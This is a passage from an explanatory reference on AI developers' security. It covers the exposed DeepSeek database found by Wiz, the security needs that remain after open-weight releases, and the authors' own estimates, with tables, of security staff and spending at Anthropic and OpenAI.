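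The database contained more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and secret keys that programs use for authentication. Anyone who found the database could have run commands on it from a web browser. Depending on its settings, an attacker might also have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server. For ethical reasons, the researchers only listed the tables, so they didn't establish how much access an attacker could have gained.

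Wiz says that it told DeepSeek immediately and that DeepSeek promptly closed the database. DeepSeek's own account is missing. WIRED's *Exposed DeepSeek Database Revealed Chat Prompts and Internal Data* reports that the company did not immediately answer a request for comment and that the researchers had not known how best to report the problem to it. Regulators in Italy and Australia made inquiries, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025).

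Wiz sells protection against this kind of mistake, so it had a commercial interest in publicising the case. That is a reason to be careful with its general warnings about AI companies, but the finding is specific. Fortune (2025) and other outlets relied on Wiz's account, so their reports don't confirm it independently.

The case is better evidence about DeepSeek's security in January 2025 than about the number of people working on it. One engineer with standard scanning software could have found the database, just as one could have found xAI's leaked key. DeepSeek may have had nobody doing this work, or it may have had a team that missed one machine during a month of sudden growth. The company was hard to reach, which suggests a small or immature security function, because an address for reporting flaws takes almost no effort to set up. The quick repair shows that somebody at DeepSeek could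 act on the warning. None of this is good evidence of DeepSeek's security staffing almost two years later.

### What remains to protect after an open release

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it has no reason to keep them secret. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights when Wiz found the database, and Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot have also released major models openly. But the DeepSeek database contained chats and keys, which are just as sensitive after an open release.

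Releasing models openly probably reduces security staff only modestly. The earlier estimate for the invented firm was about 30 full-time equivalents for countable tasks at RAND's SL3. Of these, 2.5 checked work involving the weights and two screened the people with access to them. If the firm released every model openly, it could cut at most those 4.5 and would still need about 25 for tasks such as guarding data centres, responding to intrusions and testing its defences. It could also need fewer of the engineers who build restricted interfaces to the weights, though the estimate doesn't show how many there are.

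Training methods may matter more to a company that gives its models away. Its competitors already have the finished model, so its lead depends on making the next one sooner or more cheaply. Some developers also publish much of their method, but papers leave out many failed experiments and practical details that a rival would want. Training data can also be valuable, or contain material that the company has no right to share.

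Models need protection until they are released. A thief who steals the final weights gains at most a month of early access if the developer publishes them a month after finishing the model, but the theft is worth far more if the developer keeps them private for a year. The developer must also protect the versions it saves during training, and any stronger model that it uses internally and never plans to release.

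Open release also makes sabotage more serious. If an intruder altered a model just before publication, everyone who downloaded it would get the altered version. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent integrated its GLM-5 model within 24 hours of its release, so a tampered model could reach very large companies in a day. A developer can reduce this risk by checking the files against a protected record before publishing them. This requires careful engineering more than a large staff.

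Few developers release the weights of all their models. Zhipu expects open models to drive technical progress and closed ones to lead in commercial use, according to ChinaTalk. It earned 74% of its 2025 revenue from installing models on customers' own infrastructure. If some of those models are closed, copies of their weights sit on machines that Zhipu doesn't run. Zhipu can encrypt the files and put security requirements in its contracts, but hiring more security staff would do little to protect those copies.

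## How wide is the range when the evidence is combined?

Anthropic is the only developer known to have published both its total staff and the share working on security, so it allows the fullest estimate. The middle estimate is about 340 full-time equivalents working on security, with a reasonable range of 160 to 460, and $350 million a year spent on security, with a reasonable range of $160 million to $660 million. These figures and the other estimates below are this reference's own calculations, and no company has published or confirmed them.

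### The estimate for Anthropic, line by line

The estimate is for 30 September 2026 and uses the engineering count, which leaves out the people who stop customers from misusing the models.

The total staff figure is the most reliable input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes it from the company's registration filing, which also gives roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024.

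The evidence for the share of staff who work on security is much weaker. The middle value, 8%, comes from Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024). The low and high values, 5% and 10%, are the ends of the range that the company expected to need from October 2024 until it dropped the expectation in February 2026. Some of these people may work on security only part-time, so the next input is the average share of their time they spend on it. Its middle value, 80%, is close to the 78% at the invented firm, where 450 people made up 350 full-time equivalents.

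The low value for the cost of each full-time equivalent is the $350,000 calculated earlier from OpenAI's advertised pay, without equity. The high value is Anthropic's average for all employees. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts that average at $106,920 a month for the third quarter, or $1.28 million a year. The middle value of $700,000 reflects a judgement that a typical security engineer gets some equity but less than a sought-after AI researcher.

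We can check the low value against Anthropic's accounts. Its personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026. According to EconoTimes, stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier and cash pay by $510 million. Stock-based pay was therefore at least $1.9 billion, which leaves at most $1.25 billion for everything else, and cash pay was at least $510 million. The company averaged about 4,000 employees in those months, so the cost without stock was between $255,000 and $630,000 per person per year, a range that includes the $350,000.

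The estimate uses the invented firm's ranges for costs outside payroll: $2,000 to $10,000 per employee for software and contractors, and 0.1% to 1% of computing spending for monitoring. Anthropic's computing spending in the second quarter was equivalent to $22.4 billion a year.

| Own calculation, 30 September 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| × share working on security | 5% | 8% | 10% |
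| = people | 265 | 424 | 530 |
| × share of their time | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| = full-time equivalents | 133 | 339 | 530 |
| × yearly cost of each | $350,000 | $700,000 | $1.28 million |
| = staff cost | $46 million | $237 million | $678 million |
| + software and contractors | $11 million | $27 million | $53 million |
| + audits and outside testing | $2 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| + secure hardware | $5 million | $15 million | $50 million |
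| + computing for monitoring | $22 million | $67 million | $224 million |
| = total a year | $86 million | $351 million | $1,015 million |

The third-quarter results that Rijo reports imply that Anthropic's operating costs are about $70 billion a year. The middle total is 0.5% of that, and the high total is 1.4%. Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, guessed in 2024 that stopping the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which for Anthropic would now be about $23 billion a year. His guess may be far too high, but even if the high total is right, it would have to be more than 20 times too high for Anthropic's present spending to be enough to stop those states.

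### Do job postings and profiles agree with it?

In April 2026, 26 of about 435 openings on Anthropic's careers page were in security, or 6.0%. If security's share of staff was the same, 318 of the 5,300 employees would work on it. But security may have more or fewer openings per employee than other departments. The share of staff can be estimated as

s = o ÷ (o + r × (1 − o))

where o is security's share of openings and r is the number of openings per security employee divided by the number per employee elsewhere. If r is 2, security makes up 3.1% of staff, or 164 people. If r is 0.5, it makes up 11.3%, or 600 people. The postings are therefore compatible with almost the whole range in the table.

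The 26 openings are more useful for judging whether the old 8% still holds. Eight per cent of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 is 75 people. The company has since added about 4,360, and if 6% of them went into security, that is another 262, for a total of 337 people, or 6.4% of staff. That share would lower the middle estimate from 339 to 270 full-time equivalents. These figures are probably too low, because the openings leave out engineers whom other teams hire for security-adjacent work. Still, they are a reason to suspect that the share has fallen a little since 2024, although Anthropic expected it to rise.

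The counts of security openings and total openings in such a calculation have to come from the same page. *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, a profile by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, gives 954 active postings in 2026, while TrueUp, a technology jobs site, listed 406 around the middle of the year. Dividing the 26 security openings by 954 gives 2.7%, which lowers the estimate from 318 people to 144 without any change in Anthropic's security hiring.

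Nobody appears to have published a count of Anthropic's security staff from professional profiles, so the profile formula can't be applied. Profiles can only check the company's total headcount, and they match other figures only some of the time. Revelio Labs counted 4,747 employees in June 2026, which fits well with 5,300 in September. But it counted 1,341 at the end of 2024, 43% more than the filing. It counted 729 at the end of 2023, while Pasricha reported 300 in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* for what appears to be about the same time.

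The overcounts may come partly from including contractors and people who wrongly list Anthropic as their employer. Revelio Labs places 133 Anthropic employees in Sub-Saharan Africa, with a median salary of $14,000, and some of them may belong to these groups. A profile count of security staff could include such people too.

Revelio Labs sorts employees into sales and marketing, finance and operations, and engineering, with no separate category for security. Its count of 1,383 engineers is mild evidence against the high estimate of 530 security staff, which would equal 38% of that count. That share is hard to believe unless many of the 530 are guards, IT staff and compliance staff whom Revelio Labs puts under operations.

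### Sources that repeat one another

Many articles report figures for Anthropic's staff and pay, but nearly all rely on the same registration filing and its amendments. Kabir's $106,920 a month per employee is $1.7 billion in personnel costs divided by three months and 5,300 employees, so multiplying it back to reach the same total would confirm nothing. Hale (2026) published a rounded version of the figure the same day in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The headline refers to wages, though much of the cost is probably stock.

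The evidence for the share has a similar problem. For the reasons given earlier, Anthropic's 8%, its 5–10% and RAND's 5% may all reflect what one company was doing in 2024, so their agreement may not come from three independent opinions.

Averaging three independent estimates that each have a typical error of 30% reduces the error to about 17%. If two of the estimates are copies of the third, the error stays at 30%, and treating them as independent would make the reported range little more than half as wide as it should be. The estimate above therefore does not give 8% extra weight for being close to other figures.

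The careers page is more independent, since Anthropic wrote it to recruit people, not to describe its security effort. Revelio Labs' count is also fairly independent of the filing, but it helps estimate total staff, which the filing already establishes.

### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. The starting point is 339 full-time equivalents and about $350 million.

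| Input changed (own calculation) | From | To | Full-time equivalents | Spending a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition: who counts | Security department only | Misuse staff included | 141–622 | $210–550 million |
| Definition: time spent | 50% | 100% | 212–424 | $260–410 million |
| Age of the percentage | 5% | 10% | 212–424 | $260–410 million |
| Total staff | 5,300 | 5,840 | 339–374 | $350–380 million |
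| Pay | $350,000 | $1.28 million | 339 | $230–550 million |
| Costs outside payroll | $40 million | $337 million | 339 | $280–570 million |

The choice of whom to count changes the headcount more than anything else. The first row uses the invented firm's proportions, in which the security department was a third of the engineering count and misuse staff added another two-thirds. Anthropic's real proportions could be quite different. Outsiders can agree on a definition, but they still won't know what Anthropic pays its security engineers. Once the definition is fixed, pay and costs outside payroll affect the spending estimate most.

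Most of the uncertainty outside payroll comes from the cost of computing for monitoring, which ranges from $22 million to $224 million. For the invented firm, staff costs mattered far more. Anthropic's computing bill is more than twice the one assumed for that firm, so the same percentages produce much larger sums.

Total staff adds little to the width of the range, because the filing gives it. The 5,840 in the table assumes that Anthropic kept growing until early December at the pace Revelio Labs recorded in the second quarter, when Anthropic added 747 people. Without the filing, someone might have used TrueUp's figure of 4,000 employees and arrived at 256 full-time equivalents.

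The age of the percentage may matter more than the table suggests, because the work has changed since 2024. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that junior jobs made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. A security department with fewer juniors and many agents could do more work with a smaller share of the company's staff. But they also found that human attention now limits how much agents can do, and someone has to review what the agents did with their access. The 5–10% range may therefore be too narrow at either end.

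### Why multiplying the extremes exaggerates the range

The high total in the first table is almost 12 times the low one, but the low total requires every uncertain input to be low at once. Suppose the share has a one-in-ten chance of being as low as 5%, and time and pay each have the same chance of being as low as their low values. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are that low is one in a thousand, which is far smaller than the column heading "Low" suggests.

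A rough correction is to square each input's effect on the total, add the squares and take the square root. The definition of who counts stays fixed, because it's a choice. On the low side, the effects on spending are $90 million for time, $90 million for the share, $120 million for pay and $70 million for costs outside payroll. Together they come to about $190 million, which puts the lower end at $160 million. On the high side, the effects are $60 million for time, $60 million for the share, $200 million for pay, $220 million for costs outside payroll and $30 million for growth in total staff. Together they come to about $310 million, which puts the upper end at $660 million.

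The same method gives 160 to 460 full-time equivalents. The high end is about three times the low end for headcount and four times for spending. These ranges are still wide, but if the inputs are roughly right, they rule out a security staff of 50 at Anthropic or security spending of $2 billion a year.

The method assumes that the inputs are independent, which is only partly true. A broad count includes more guards and compliance staff, who probably earn less than engineers, so a high headcount may go with lower average pay. That would narrow the true range for spending somewhat. But a company that assigns many people to security may also buy more monitoring, which would widen the range. The ends of each input's range are judgements rather than measurements, so the combined range has no exact probability.

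Neither total includes Anthropic's temporary reassignment of engineers in the spring or the cost of delaying its next model.

### A shorter version for OpenAI

OpenAI has published neither of the two main inputs. Pasricha put its headcount at 770, apparently in late 2023, which is far too old to use. In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson tallied safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Revelio Labs counted 4,000 people at Anthropic at about that time, which leaves roughly 7,000 for the other three. The calculation uses an assumed range of 4,000 to 8,000 employees for OpenAI, with a middle value of 5,500, to allow for growth since then.

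Security's share of OpenAI's staff has to be estimated from Anthropic's. Security and IT jobs together made up 5.3% of OpenAI's openings in October 2026 and 6.0% of Anthropic's in April. Reducing Anthropic's 8% staff share in the same proportion gives 7% for OpenAI. The middle estimate is 5,500 × 7% × 80%, or 308 full-time equivalents. Multiplying the extremes gives a range of 100 to 800, and the square-root method gives about 140 to 520.

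At Anthropic's unit costs, the middle estimate implies a security payroll of about $215 million a year, with a range of roughly $60 million to $450 million. Adding the costs outside payroll would require OpenAI's computing bill, which is not in any public filing.

OpenAI's range contains the whole of Anthropic's, so the public evidence can't show which company has the larger security team. The similar middle values aren't evidence that the teams are similar in size, because the OpenAI estimate uses a share taken from Anthropic. That estimate also leaves out the production engineers who reportedly moved to security work in August 2026, because their number isn't public.

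### Why Google DeepMind resists an estimate

Better data would narrow the estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI but might not help much with DeepMind, which shares Google's security staff. Even if Google published a complete list of those staff, someone would still have to decide how much of each person's work to assign to DeepMind. In the earlier example of a shared department, the number of employees was known exactly, and the estimates ranged from 115 to 940 people only because the accounting methods differed. The same problem applies to Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent.

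The table below grades the evidence for each developer. "Direct" means the company has published a figure for the quantity itself. "Indirect" means public figures allow a rough calculation with at least one borrowed assumption, and "absent" means they don't allow even a rough calculation. For the Chinese developers, the grades reflect mainly English-language evidence.

| Developer | Security staff | Security spending | Best starting point |
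|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Direct, but from 2024 | Indirect | Its 8% share, staff total and personnel costs |
| OpenAI | Indirect | Indirect, payroll only | Job openings by team and advertised pay |
| Google DeepMind | Absent | Absent | Alphabet's accounts, which don't separate it |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Absent | Absent | Group accounts that mix AI with older businesses |
| xAI | Absent | Absent | One advertisement for a security operations manager |
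| Mistral | Absent | Absent | EU code of practice, with details going mainly to the regulator |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | Indirect | Indirect | Staff totals and pay at the end of 2025 |
| Alibaba, Tencent | Absent | Absent | Security departments shared with cloud and other businesses |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot | Absent | Absent | Chinese-language job postings, which nobody appears to have counted in English |
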